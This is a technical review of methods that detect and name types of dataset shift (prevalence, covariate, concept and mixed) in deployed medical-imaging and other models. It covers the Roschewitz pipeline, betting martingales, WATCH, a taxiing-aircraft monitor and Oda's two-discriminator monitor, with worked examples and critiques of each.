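Under a pure label shift, the sum over the classes k gives how many times as common images like x have become. In the invented hospital, flagged patients used to have a 50% chance of being sick. When an epidemic doubles the prevalence from 10% to 20%, the ratios are 2 for sick patients and 0.89 for healthy ones, so flagged patients should become 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.89 = 1.44 times as common. The flag rate rises by that factor, from 18% to 26%. Dividing by the sum undoes the change and returns the average probability to the old prevalence.

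### What each test detects

The researchers used four image datasets. PadChest contains chest X-rays from Spain, taken with two scanners, and RSNA is another chest X-ray dataset. The model detects pneumonia in both. EMBED contains American mammograms from six scanners, and the model sorts them into four classes of breast density. RETINA combines three collections of eye images from the US, India and France, in which the model detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

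To create shifts, they drew test sets with a chosen share of sick patients, women, scanners or collection sites. They repeated each draw 200 times and counted how often each test raised an alarm. Roschewitz and colleagues give these detection rates for PadChest with 1,000 test images:

| Test | Prevalence, 4% to 20% | Women, 51% to 25% | Phillips scanner, 42% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-based | 100% | 5% | 75% |
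| Feature-based | 65% | 100% | 100% |

The combined test averaged close to 100% across the three shifts. The output test detected the change in women only 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate, so the pneumonia model's outputs contained essentially no sign of that shift. In the preprint, output tests detected under 5% of gender shifts in the chest X-ray datasets. With 250 mammogram exams, output tests detected 25% of scanner shifts, while feature tests detected at least 80%, except when the features came from a network with random weights.

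Roschewitz and colleagues also compared networks for producing the features. Self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, worked best. The published version uses SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to represent the two copies similarly and other pictures differently. To tell thousands of pictures apart, the network must keep many of their characteristics, which on an X-ray can include the patient's sex and the scanner, whereas a pneumonia classifier can discard these without making more mistakes.

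When the share of women in RSNA fell from 44% to 25%, neither the pneumonia model's own features nor those of a network trained to classify everyday photographs revealed the change, even in large test sets. Self-supervised networks detected 85% of gender shifts on average with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. A self-supervised network trained only on everyday photographs sometimes did better than one trained on medical images, so a hospital may not need to train its own.

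A MICCAI reviewer asked whether self-supervised features might leave out some characteristics altogether. The researchers replied that self-supervised networks detected covariate shift better than supervised ones in every scenario. That is a good reason to prefer them, but SimCLR trains the network to ignore certain alterations, so a real change that resembles one of those alterations could still be hard to detect.

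False alarms stayed near 5% except on EMBED, where the output test raised somewhat too many. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the excess to chance differences in small samples from an unbalanced dataset, but a significance threshold already allows for chance differences. A more likely cause is that each exam contributes four similar images. If the test treated these as independent observations, it would overstate the evidence for a shift.

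### How often the pipeline gives the right name

With 1,000 test images, the pipeline correctly named 95% of prevalence shifts. This is about as high as the design allows, assuming step 4 uses the usual 5% significance level, because even with a perfect prevalence estimate, the repeated feature test would wrongly find a remaining difference about one time in 20.

Mixed shifts were harder, at 85% overall:

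| Dataset | What changed along with prevalence | Correctly named "mixed" |
|---|---|---|
| RETINA | Site | 100% |
| RSNA | Share of women | 97% |
| EMBED | Scanner | 79% |
| PadChest | Scanner | 77% |
| PadChest | Share of women | 75% |

The bottom three rates are too close to rank, because with 200 draws a rate of 75% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The draws also come from the same images and the same trained model, so they can't be used to estimate how much the rate would vary between hospitals. For EMBED, the 1,000 images come from only 250 exams.

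Most of these shifts are large. In the published version, Roschewitz and colleagues raise the prevalence of pneumonia in PadChest from 4% to 15% or 25% in the mixed cases, and one case includes only women. An epidemic that raised prevalence from 4% to 6% would be much harder to identify.

RETINA's perfect score also needs careful interpretation. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) uses the same three collections and lists differences in scanner, prevalence and population between them. The images range from phone pictures to high-quality scans, so a feature test can use many differences to distinguish the sites. There are far fewer such differences when a hospital replaces one good scanner with another.

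Accuracy fell with smaller test sets. The preprint concludes that 500 images are enough for more than 80% accuracy across all shifts and datasets. The published version, which leaves out RSNA, reports 91% for prevalence shifts and 87% for covariate shifts at that size, but only 75% for mixed shifts. The preprint's claim was therefore too optimistic for mixed shifts, which matter most here.

These rates measure how often the pipeline labels a mixed shift as mixed, not how often a "mixed" label is correct. Suppose 10 of every 100 shifts at a hospital are mixed. At a rate of 85%, the pipeline labels 8.5 of them correctly on average. If it also labels 10% of the other 90 as mixed, that adds nine wrong labels, so about half of its "mixed" labels are wrong.

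### Where the logic goes wrong

The pipeline's weak point is the prevalence estimate in step 2, which assumes that each class looks the same as before. A mixed shift that includes a new scanner violates that assumption. Calling the scanner change a covariate shift, as *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also does, doesn't remove the problem.

In the hospital example, the scanner change alone lowers the share of low scores from 82% to 74%. The matching equation makes the same error as the iterative procedure described earlier and estimates the prevalence at 15.5% instead of 10%. A reference set with 15.5% sick patients would have 77.6% low scores, so the adjustment wrongly removes more than half of the 8-point gap caused by the scanner.

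The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 8 percentage points before the adjustment and 3.6 after it. If each sample has 1,000 patients, a gap has to reach about 6 points to be significant at the 5% level. The outputs therefore usually differ significantly before the adjustment but not after it, so the pipeline reports a mixed shift, which would lead the hospital to look for an epidemic that had not occurred.

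Now suppose the epidemic and the scanner change both happen, on the smaller scale from the earlier example. The true prevalence is 15%, and the equation gives 17.9%. The remaining gap is only 1.7 points, so with 1,000 patients the pipeline usually returns the right answer, "mixed". But with 50,000 patients in each sample, any gap above about 0.9 points is significant, so the outputs still differ after the adjustment and the pipeline wrongly returns "covariate shift".

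These are the most likely answers for the hospital, assuming that the feature test always notices the new scanner:

| What happened | Correct answer | With 1,000 patients | With 50,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic only | Prevalence | Prevalence | Prevalence |
| Scanner only | Covariate | Mixed | Covariate |
| Both | Mixed | Mixed | Covariate |
| Prevalence halves, new scanner masks it | Mixed | Covariate | Covariate |

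In the masked case with 1,000 patients, the outputs don't differ significantly, so the pipeline never reaches "mixed". The artefact that makes one in nine healthy patients look sick produces exactly the same images as the epidemic. Because the pipeline checks for prevalence shift first, it reports "prevalence shift" at any sample size.

When the method mislabels a mixed shift, it should therefore usually call it "covariate shift", because it reports "mixed" only if a change in prevalence explains the outputs almost completely. It should mislabel a pure scanner shift as "mixed" only when the scanner's effect on the outputs resembles a change in prevalence and the sample is too small to reveal the difference.

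The reported figures support only part of this. Accuracy on mixed shifts rose as test sets grew towards 1,000 images, so at those sizes a lack of data was a bigger problem than remaining gaps in the outputs. The reversal in the hospital example may appear only with far larger samples than Roschewitz and colleagues used.

The PadChest results fit less well with the idea that distorted prevalence estimates cause the naming errors. A scanner change affects the pneumonia model's outputs, but a change in the share of women hardly does, so it shouldn't disturb the prevalence estimate much. Mixed shifts involving the share of women should then be easier to name than those involving scanners, but the rates of correct naming were similar, at 75% for the share of women and 77% for scanners. The comparison isn't exact, since one of the scanner cases had a larger rise in prevalence. A distorted estimate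 can't be the main reason for the errors in shifts involving the share of women.

"Covariate shift" is still the most likely wrong answer in those cases. The test on self-supervised features detected every gender shift at 1,000 images, so it should rarely have missed one here and reported "prevalence shift". The resampling may be causing the error. Roschewitz and colleagues use at most 2,000 reference images, and at 4% prevalence only about 80 of those show pneumonia. Raising the share to 15% means either repeating sick patients' scans or discarding most of the healthy ones. Repeated scans make the sample look more informative than it is, which could leave a spurious difference in the outputs. RETINA has plenty of both healthy and diseased images, and its mixed shifts caused no such problem.

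More reassuringly, with 500 images the pipeline correctly named pure scanner shifts more than 80% of the time in every dataset and at every strength. False "mixed" answers were therefore uncommon, either because the change in outputs wasn't significant or because no prevalence could reproduce it.

### A correct name doesn't make the estimate correct

An experiment in the preprint's appendix tests the prevalence estimate directly. Roschewitz and colleagues took PadChest, where 3% of patients had pneumonia, and used the estimator to recalibrate the model under three shifts:

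- They raised the prevalence to 20%. The estimate matched the true value, and recalibration worked.
- They raised the share of scans from the Phillips scanner from 40% to 90%. Recalibration made the model's probabilities much worse than before.
- They made both changes. Recalibration failed again.

Even when the pipeline correctly reports a mixed shift, the prevalence it computed beforehand can be badly wrong if the shift involves a new scanner. An engineer might then use that number to correct the model's probabilities. It is safer to correct the images first, run the model on them, and then estimate the prevalence. A few biopsy results would help check the estimate.

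A reviewer similarly objected that, without labels, a change in outputs could come from a new prevalence or from a model that generalises poorly to new data. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that the pipeline also uses image features for this reason. Their reply is only half convincing, because features can show that the images changed but not how much of the change in outputs came from the images. In the hospital's scanner-only case, the pipeline has both outputs and features and still gives the wrong answer.

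Another reviewer pointed out that the researchers never tested whether naming the shift leads to a better repair. The appendix shows that the wrong repair does harm, but not how much accuracy or calibration a hospital would gain by following all of the pipeline's answers, including the wrong ones.

Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that "covariate shift" is a broad category that doesn't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, although the first might call for image correction and the second for retraining. They suggest adding metadata such as age, sex and scanner model, but warn against relying on it alone, because it covers only recorded attributes and can't reveal a change in prevalence.

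The pipeline also cannot identify concept shift. If radiologists adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, the images and the model's outputs stay the same, so the pipeline reports "no shift" even though some of those outputs are now wrong.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have independently replicated the identification step. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, which is about monitoring models that outline organs for radiotherapy, discusses the work and presents such methods as a possible later addition.

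The closest independent evidence comes from Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* They altered chest X-rays with ten kinds of change, such as blur, noise and rotation, at three strengths each, and tested two public classifiers using samples of 200 images. A test on the classifiers' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a test on their outputs in 52%. On unaltered images, both tests raised alarms in only one or two of 30 samples.

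The gap supports the idea that features and outputs reveal different changes. But the 52% is a concern for step 5, because Badea and colleagues altered only the images, not the patients, so outputs often changed without any change in prevalence. The pipeline would still give the right answer if the prevalence adjustment failed to explain those changes, but the study didn't test this. The evidence is also limited because the features came from the classifiers themselves, not from a self-supervised network, and both classifiers fell short of the minimum accuracy the researchers had set. The pattern held in two further models that met the minimum set for them, where feature tests caught 57 of 60 cases and output tests caught 36.

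Badea and colleagues also shifted the internal features in directions that the classifier's final layer ignores. The feature test raised an alarm all six times, although the outputs changed by no more than rounding error. In a hospital, this pattern would be labeled "covariate shift", and staff might spend weeks correcting images for a classifier whose predictions hadn't changed.

The opposite also happened in the two further models, when the researchers shifted the features just enough to move the outputs by a fixed amount. The output test detected all four of the larger shifts, but the feature test detected none. If that happened in the pipeline, step 4 would find no difference in features and the pipeline would report "prevalence shift", even though the prevalence had not changed. Because these shifts are artificial, they show that the mistake is possible but not how common it would be.

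An operator who knows which changes to expect can estimate their effect on a model's performance in advance. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) does this for the PadChest and EMBED datasets, under changes in scanner, patient population and both together. For scanner changes in PadChest, its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual changes in performance, compared with 0.30 for the best simpler method. When both scanner and population changed, the method correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for every model it covered. It could help a hospital decide which shifts are worth identifying, but it doesn't identify a shift that has already happened.

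Work on wearable sensors comes closer to using the identified shift to choose a correction. *REFIT* (2026) identifies the kind of change in a sensor's readings, such as the change caused by wearing the sensor rotated, and applies the matching correction without labels. It identified the kind of change correctly in 74.9% of cases, including cases with no change, compared with 46.4% for a method that picks a correction by the model's confidence.

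The same experiments show why it matters to identify the type of shift. When the readings had a constant offset, AdaBN, a general-purpose adaptation method, raised accuracy from 33.7% to 86.0%. When the sensor was rotated, AdaBN raised it only from 19.6% to 34.3%. These experiments tested one kind of change at a time, so they don't show whether *REFIT* could identify and correct a rotation and an offset together.

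## Running parallel sequential tests for different shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues' pipeline tests one batch of new images at a time, so false alarms would add up if a hospital ran it every morning. Sequential tests avoid this by collecting evidence case by case, under a single false-alarm limit for the whole stream. An operator can run several side by side, one per type of shift, and infer the type from which tests raise an alarm. This works if each test responds to only one type of shift, which is hard to arrange.

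### Betting that the data have changed

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents a family of sequential tests for monitoring deployed models. Each test works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each new case that the data no longer look like the reference. If nothing has changed, the game is fair and the gambler is unlikely to get rich, so large winnings are evidence of a shift.

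1. Score how strange each new case is. If the model predicts a number, the score can be the size of its error.
2. Convert the score to a conformal p-value, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large. A random number breaks ties. A case with an unusually large error gets a p-value near 0.
3. Bet on the p-value. If nothing has changed, all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. One simple bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, which pays off when p-values are small. Another multiplies it by 0.5 + p, which pays off when they are large.
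4. Raise an alarm if the money reaches a threshold c.

Suppose a model predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, and its errors on nine reference patients were 1, 2, 3, ..., 9 days. Its prediction for a new patient is off by 8.5 days. Of the ten errors, one is larger than 8.5 and one (the new error itself) is equal to it, so the p-value is a random number between 0.1 and 0.2. If it is 0.15, the first bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.35. Sixteen p-values of 0.15 in a row would turn 1 unit into about 122.

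A less extreme change also shows up quickly. If every new error falls among the larger half of the reference errors, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The money then grows by about 24% per patient and reaches 100 after about 21 patients.

If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler's expected money stays at 1, even if the gambler stops on reaching c. A gambler who stops has at least c, so the probability of ever reaching c is at most 1/c. Otherwise, the expected money would exceed 1. With c = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

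Statisticians call the gambler's money a test martingale. The bound requires the p-values to be independent, which they are if the order of the cases carries no information.

While nothing changes, the expected amount stays at 1, but a typical gambler slowly loses money. After 100 such patients, someone who always made the first bet would typically have about 0.01 left, and would then need about 42 patients instead of 21 to reach 100. Practical strategies split the money between bets and move it towards those that have been winning.

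### Separate bets on labels and appearance

In *Testing for concept shift online*, Vovk (2020) ran two such tests in parallel on USPS, a set of 9,298 handwritten digits. One tests for changes in the mix of labels, and the other for changes in P(X|Y), how each digit looks, which Vovk calls concept shift. The second test compares each new image only with earlier images of the same digit, so a surge of 7s can't raise its false-alarm probability above the limit.

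Both tests made enormous profits. The appearance test ended with about 10⁵⁵ units, and the product of the two amounts exceeded 10⁹³. Each test detects a different kind of shift, so the two alarms together identify a compound shift: both the mix of digits and their appearance changed. When Vovk shuffled the digits, both tests quickly lost money, as expected.

The evidence for the change in appearance is more secure than the evidence for the change in labels. Vovk proves that changes in the labels cannot inflate the appearance test, but he gives no such proof for the label test. That test's scores come from distances between images, so a change in appearance might affect them too.

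The amounts also don't measure the size of each shift. In the paper's first version, Vovk scored strangeness differently, and the appearance test reached only about 10¹⁰ on the same digits. At the time, he concluded that label shift alone could explain the change.

In the invented hospital, tests like these could distinguish an epidemic from a faulty scanner and raise both alarms if both happened. But they need a label for every case, and the biopsies take weeks. They also need enough earlier cases of each class for comparison, and they don't apply directly to models that predict a number.

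### The two monitors in WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system of the same name that works whether a model predicts numbers or classes, and is meant to ignore harmless changes. Its motivating example is a model that predicts sepsis from patient records. A shift towards young adults is harmless, because they were common in the training data and their risk is easy to predict. A shift towards patients much older than those in the training data is harmful, and so is a new microbe that is especially severe in children.

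The first monitor uses only inputs and scores each new patient by the distance to the most similar earlier patient. The second scores the model's prediction errors, so unlike the first, it needs labels.

The error monitor starts as an ordinary betting test. When the input monitor's betting wealth passes a set threshold, WATCH trains a domain classifier and uses its output to reweight the reference errors so they match the new input distribution.

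Suppose 80% of the reference patients are younger, with small errors, and 20% are older, with large errors. Then the share of older patients among new patients rises to 50%, and nothing else changes. Without weights, half of the new p-values fall between 0 and 0.2, and the wealth of a gambler who bets on small p-values reaches 100 after about 47 patients. The right weights make older patients count for half of the reference too. Older patients' p-values then spread from 0 to 0.5 and younger patients' from 0.5 to 1, so the bet is fair again.

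If the reference data contain nobody like a new patient, most of the weight falls on that patient, and the model's prediction interval becomes too wide to be useful. WATCH then deliberately lowers the p-value to raise the alarm sooner.

Prinster and colleagues diagnose the shift from the combination of alarms:

| Input monitor | Error monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No shift detected |
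| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, corrected by the weights |
| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

The input monitor's threshold affects the diagnosis. If it is too low, chance alone may set off the input monitor, and a later concept shift will look like an extreme covariate shift. If it is too high, a covariate shift may set off the error monitor first and look like a concept shift.

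### Detection delays and false alarms

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on three tables of data, covering medical spending, bike rentals and superconducting materials. They simulated concept shifts by changing the labels according to selected inputs, and counted how many cases passed before the alarm. They also ran the tests that Podkopaev and Ramdas developed for harmful shifts. These are the average delays over 200 runs:

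| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% limit | WATCH, scheduled | Podkopaev and Ramdas, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The 1% limit covers the monitor's whole life. The scheduled versions guarantee only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20,000 cases. WATCH's scheduled version in effect starts a new gambler at every case and adds up their money, so some gamblers have had no time to lose money before the shift.

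WATCH was more than three times as fast under the 1% limit. Part of the gap probably comes from what each test measures. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test looks for a rise in the share of outcomes that fall outside the prediction interval, while WATCH responds to any change in the distribution of errors. In the scheduled comparison, WATCH was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. (It also took much less computing time, at 0.7 seconds against 82 on the medical data.)

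Reweighting changed these delays little, to within about four cases of those for an unweighted betting test, but it reduced unnecessary alarms. When the researchers shifted the medical data towards younger, better-educated people, the prediction intervals still contained the correct answer at least 90% of the time. The unweighted test raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH didn't.

Results on corrupted images were similar. With mild corruption of CIFAR-10, WATCH raised an average of 12.2 unnecessary alarms, compared with 34.3 for the unweighted test, but it missed slightly more of the harmful shifts (6.6 compared with 5.9). Under the most severe corruption, it missed fewer (0.9 compared with 1.2) and detected shifts about 40 cases sooner.

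The evidence for the diagnoses is weaker. Prinster and colleagues plot both monitors' average money over 200 runs on the medical data, and the averages follow the expected pattern for each type of shift. But they don't report how many individual runs gave the wrong diagnosis, and the averages could look right even if many did.

### When covariate and concept shift coincide

Suppose the share of older patients again rises from 20% to 50%, but a new microbe also makes the model's errors on younger patients as large as those on older ones. The input monitor raises an alarm because of the change in age. WATCH then correctly weights the reference errors so that older patients account for half the total weight. Because every new error is large, the p-values all fall between 0 and 0.5, and the error monitor raises an alarm after about 21 more patients.

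Both monitors have now raised alarms, so the diagnosis is incorrectly given as extreme covariate shift. The covariate shift was mild enough for the weights to correct, and the diagnosis misses the concept shift. The hospital might respond by collecting more data on older patients while continuing to trust its old labels for younger patients, even though the predictions that have become worse are those for younger patients.

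This follows from the rule, which has no outcome for two simultaneous shifts. Prinster and colleagues tested benign covariate shift, extreme covariate shift and concept shift separately, both in the paper and in the *Supplement to Submission 9679 Author Response*, which contains extra experiments for the conference's reviewers. They don't report testing covariate and concept shift together or discuss how the rule would handle both, but they list "finer-grained root-cause analysis" as future work.

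Their statistical hypothesis supports a weaker conclusion than their rule gives. The reweighted error monitor tests whether P(Y|X) is unchanged and the weights are accurate, so an alarm means that at least one of these is false. When the input monitor has also raised an alarm, the rule assumes that inaccurate weights caused the error alarm. A more accurate diagnosis would be "extreme covariate shift, concept shift, or both".

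Bad weights can come from the choice of estimator rather than an extreme shift. In one synthetic example, WATCH raised an alarm when it estimated the weights with logistic regression, but adapted when it used a neural network on the same data.

The rule can also fail when the shifts happen at different times. If a mild covariate shift sets off the input monitor in March and a concept shift sets off the other monitor in June, both alarms will be on, and the diagnosis will again be extreme covariate shift unless someone reset the input monitor in between. A single label shift, such as an epidemic, could cause the same mistake because it changes both P(X) and P(Y|X).

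One remedy is to check the errors on new patients who closely resemble reference patients. In the example, errors on younger patients have grown even though the reference data contain plenty of younger patients, which a covariate shift can't explain. DISDE, the method Liu and colleagues used, similarly compares accuracy on inputs common to both datasets.

### A correction to WATCH's theory

The first four versions of the paper contained a false theorem, which stated that weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution as long as the weights are exactly right. Prinster and colleagues found the mistake through a review of the theory that they did with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 while preparing the fifth version.

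The counterexample uses three coin flips. The first two are fair. If they match, the third is fair too, but if they differ, the third always lands the same way as the second. Each p-value is still uniform by itself, but the second helps predict the third. When the second p-value is below one half, the third falls below one third about 46% of the time instead of 33%. A gambler who knows this can make an average profit of 8.3% on the third flip even though the null hypothesis is true, so the 1/c bound no longer holds.

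The corrected theorem adds the condition that each new case may depend on which earlier cases occurred but not on their order. Independent cases with a covariate shift satisfy this automatically, so the correction doesn't affect the paper's experiments.

A gap that matters more in practice is that once WATCH starts reweighting, it compares every new case with the same fixed reference set. If the errors in that set are unusually small, all later p-values will be too low, and a gambler may profit even without a shift. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem then strictly covers only the first reweighted case. To extend the guarantee, they have to assume that the reference set is large enough for its errors to match the true distribution, or draw a new reference set for every case. The 1% limit is therefore an approximation for WATCH as they ran it, and it is less reliable when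 the reference set is small.

### An aircraft with a noisy camera or a new airport

Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, used parallel tests on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a controller steers it back towards the centreline. The researchers either added increasing noise to the images, to simulate a failing sensor, or switched to images from an airport that wasn't in the training data.

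One monitor receives the images, and the other receives the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline. Each uses a neural network to predict which of two samples is more recent. A correct prediction multiplies the monitor's score, which starts at 1, by 1.46, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. If nothing has changed, the network can do no better than chance, and because the two factors average to 1, the expected score stays at 1. The monitor raises an alarm when its score reaches 100, which takes at least 13 rounds even if the network is always right.

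Over 100 repetitions, the sensor alarm came after 14.9 rounds on average and the airport alarm after 21.7. Vovk's tests took 38.1 and 62.8 rounds, respectively. There were no false alarms when nothing changed. The sensor result is close to the minimum of 13 rounds, so the network's predictions must have been correct almost every time.

Hindy and colleagues then added a third monitor for image brightness and recorded when each one raised an alarm:

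| Shift | Image monitor | Position monitor | Brightness monitor | Correct monitor first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 15.5 | 26.2 | Never | 100% |
| New airport | 22.7 | 16.4 | Never | 100% |
| Lower brightness | 23.0 | 28.8 | 17.7 | 89% |

Sensor noise alone eventually sets off the position monitor, and a new airport alone sets off the image monitor. Two alarms therefore don't imply two shifts, so the researchers base the diagnosis on whichever alarm comes first. This rule is sensible for single shifts, but it can identify only one component of a compound shift.

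Hindy and colleagues report diagnosis results for images of the original runway, noisy images of that runway, and images of a new airport, but not for noisy images of the new airport. In a longer simulation, shifts of both kinds arrived at random, on average as often as every 50 rounds, so a second shift may sometimes have arrived before the first was repaired. For that simulation, they report only the average error and the number of crashes. They acknowledge in the appendix that shifts may occur together in practice.

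Their experiment on repairs suggests how much error could remain after missing one component of a combined shift. At the new airport, the model's mean squared error rose from 0.17 to 0.771. Replacing the camera, the wrong repair, left it at 0.759, while retraining with more weight on recent images cut it to 0.225. If noise and a new airport arrived together and the image monitor raised the first alarm, replacing the camera would probably leave the error near 0.76.

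Restarting the monitors after each repair could reveal the other shift. Once the camera is clean, the position monitor should raise its alarm about 16 rounds later. In the simulation, an aircraft at the new airport left the runway after about 85 rounds without intervention, so there might be time for a second diagnosis.

The time between alarms might also help show whether one shift or both occurred. After sensor noise alone, the position monitor raised its alarm about 11 rounds after the image monitor. After a new airport alone, the image monitor raised its alarm about six rounds after the position monitor. If both shifts happened together, each monitor would respond to a different shift, and the alarms might come almost simultaneously. Hindy and colleagues didn't test this. The average delay at the new airport also differed by about five rounds between their first experiment and this one,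 so small gaps may not be reliable.

### Sharing a false-alarm limit

A threshold of 100 limits each taxiing monitor to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. With three monitors, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 3%. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) has the same issue, because it proposes running three betting tests and retraining when any one crosses its threshold.

The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction. To keep the total false-alarm probability at or below 1%, an operator with three monitors would raise each threshold to 300. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) applies this correction to two betting tests, giving each a threshold of 2/α for a total limit of α. The limit can also be split unequally. For example, an operator could give 0.8% to one test and 0.2% to another by setting their thresholds to 125 and 500.

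Dividing the limit adds little delay because the gambler's money grows exponentially. In the taxiing experiment, raising the threshold from 100 to 300 increases the minimum delay from 13 rounds to 16. With ten monitors and a threshold of 1,000, it would be 19. The extra delay is longer for weak shifts, where the money grows more slowly.

Vovk's label and appearance tests can also be combined by multiplying their martingales. The product is a valid test martingale because the two tests' p-values are independent when nothing has changed. If both martingales grow by 24% per case, the product reaches 100 after about 11 cases, while each alone needs about 21. But an alarm from the product doesn't identify which component changed, and the product can be slower than a single test if only one component changed and the other test's martingale is shrinking.

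These limits apply to one run of the monitors, which ends when the operator resets them. Oda points out that controlling false alarms across repeated restarts also requires dividing the limit among the restarts.

They also cover only alarms raised when nothing has changed, not wrong diagnoses after a real shift. For the taxiing aircraft, raising every threshold to 300 would make false alarms rarer, but a noisy camera would still eventually set off the position monitor. To limit wrong diagnoses, each test needs a guarantee that holds even when something it isn't testing for changes. Vovk's appearance test has such a guarantee for changes in the label mix, and WATCH's error monitor has one for covariate shift, but only if its weights are accurate.

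## Measuring input change and rule change separately in data streams

A monitor would make fewer wrong diagnoses if its measure of rule change stayed at zero when only the inputs moved, however far they moved. Oda built a monitor around such a measure. It compares a reference window with a sliding window of recent cases and computes one number for the change in P(X) and another for the change in P(Y|X). Both numbers can rise together, so the monitor can in principle measure both parts of a compound shift, but it needs labels to do so.

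### Two classifiers that guess the window

Pool equal numbers of cases from the two windows, and write Z for the window a case came from. Someone who knows nothing about a case can only guess its window, and information theory puts that uncertainty at ln 2, or about 0.693. The mutual information I(Z;X) is how much seeing the input reduces this uncertainty on average. It obeys a chain rule:

I(Z;X,Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X)

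The left side is the total information that the input and label together give about the window. I(Z;X), or I_x, is the information from the input alone. I(Z;Y|X), or D, is what the label adds once the input is known. If more older patients arrive but the rule is unchanged, a patient's age gives some information about the window, but the diagnosis adds none, so D is zero.

Two classifiers are enough to estimate both terms:

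1. Train one classifier to guess the window from the input alone.
2. Train another to guess it from the input and the label.
3. On held-out cases, compute each classifier's cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct window. Pure guessing scores 0.693 and certainty scores 0.
4. I_x is ln 2 minus the input-only classifier's cross-entropy. D is the input-only classifier's cross-entropy minus the joint classifier's.

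Suppose a bank changes its rule so that one in five applicants gets the opposite decision, while the applicants stay the same. The input-only classifier does no better than chance, so it scores ln 2, or 0.693. The joint classifier is always right on the affected fifth and at chance on the rest, so it scores 0.8 × ln 2, or 0.555. I_x is therefore 0 and D is 0.139, which is 20% of ln 2. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) proves that D divided by ln 2 equals the share of inputs whose label changed, as long as the inputs haven't shifted and each input has only one possible label.

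A common alternative is to train a model on each window and test it on the other. This mixes input change with rule change, because each model has to extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs. In a simulation where only the inputs changed, this method's score rose from 0.001 to 0.346, while D stayed within 0.002 of zero.

The estimate of D can be wrong, though, if either classifier is too weak. If the input-only classifier misses part of the input change and the labels reveal that part, the estimate rises even though the rule is the same, and a pure input shift can look like a compound one. Oda constructed such a case by changing only the spread of the inputs, which a linear classifier can't recognise. The estimate was 0.024 when the true value was zero, and a more flexible classifier removed the error. A weak joint classifier can instead hide a rule change.

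### Three verdicts and a ceiling

The monitor turns the two numbers into one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Real | D is statistically significant and above a minimum size | Retrain |
| Virtual | Only I_x is above its threshold | Reweight or recalibrate |
| Incomparable | I_x is above 0.9 ln 2, or about 0.62, and D gives no alarm | Collect data or reset the reference |

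"Real" means concept shift and "virtual" means covariate shift. The third verdict is needed because the window holds only ln 2 of uncertainty in total, so whatever the inputs reveal is no longer available for the labels to reveal:

D ≤ ln 2 − I_x

At an I_x of 0.31, D can be at most 0.38. At the 0.9 ln 2 ceiling, it can be at most 0.07.

When the rule reverses completely, so that every yes becomes a no, D reaches its upper limit. Without an input shift, that limit is 0.693, which correctly indicates that 100% of inputs are affected. At an I_x of 0.31, the same reversal gives a D of 0.38, as if only 55% of inputs were affected, and at the ceiling of I_x, as if only 10% were. A strong input shift therefore makes any rule change look smaller, so a small D doesn't prove that the rule is unchanged.

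An I_x of 0.31 is already a big shift. If age group were the only input, the share of older patients would have to rise from about 13% to 87% to produce it. The ceiling is a design choice, but setting it at 0.8 or 0.95 of ln 2 changed no decisions in Oda's benchmark because no shift there came close to it.

When the inputs and the rule both change strongly, the verdict is "real" by design, provided that D passes its test. In the case that WATCH misdiagnosed, the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50% while a new microbe makes younger patients harder to predict. I_x is only about 0.05, which allows D to be large, so the verdict should be "real". That is more useful than WATCH's "extreme covariate shift", but an engineer would still need to look at the two measurements to learn that the age mix had changed too.

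### Results on simulated streams

Oda tested the monitor on four families of simulated streams, with 20,000 cases per stream and ten random seeds per family. At case 10,000, a threshold in the labelling rule changes in the SEA family, the rule itself changes in the STAGGER family, and only the inputs change in the third family. Nothing changes in the fourth. Oda compared the monitor with methods including ADWIN, DDM and Page–Hinkley, which track a model's errors, and D3, a domain classifier that uses only inputs.

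| Detector | False alarms | Missed changes | Correct type | Delay in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of SEA | 50% | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 50% | 21–660 |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 50% | 90–690 |
| D3 | 0% | All rule changes | 50% | 1,000 |
| WATCH (re-implemented) | 20% | 60% of SEA | 100% | 34–5,506 |
| Two-number monitor | 0% | 0% | 100% | 500–1,650 |

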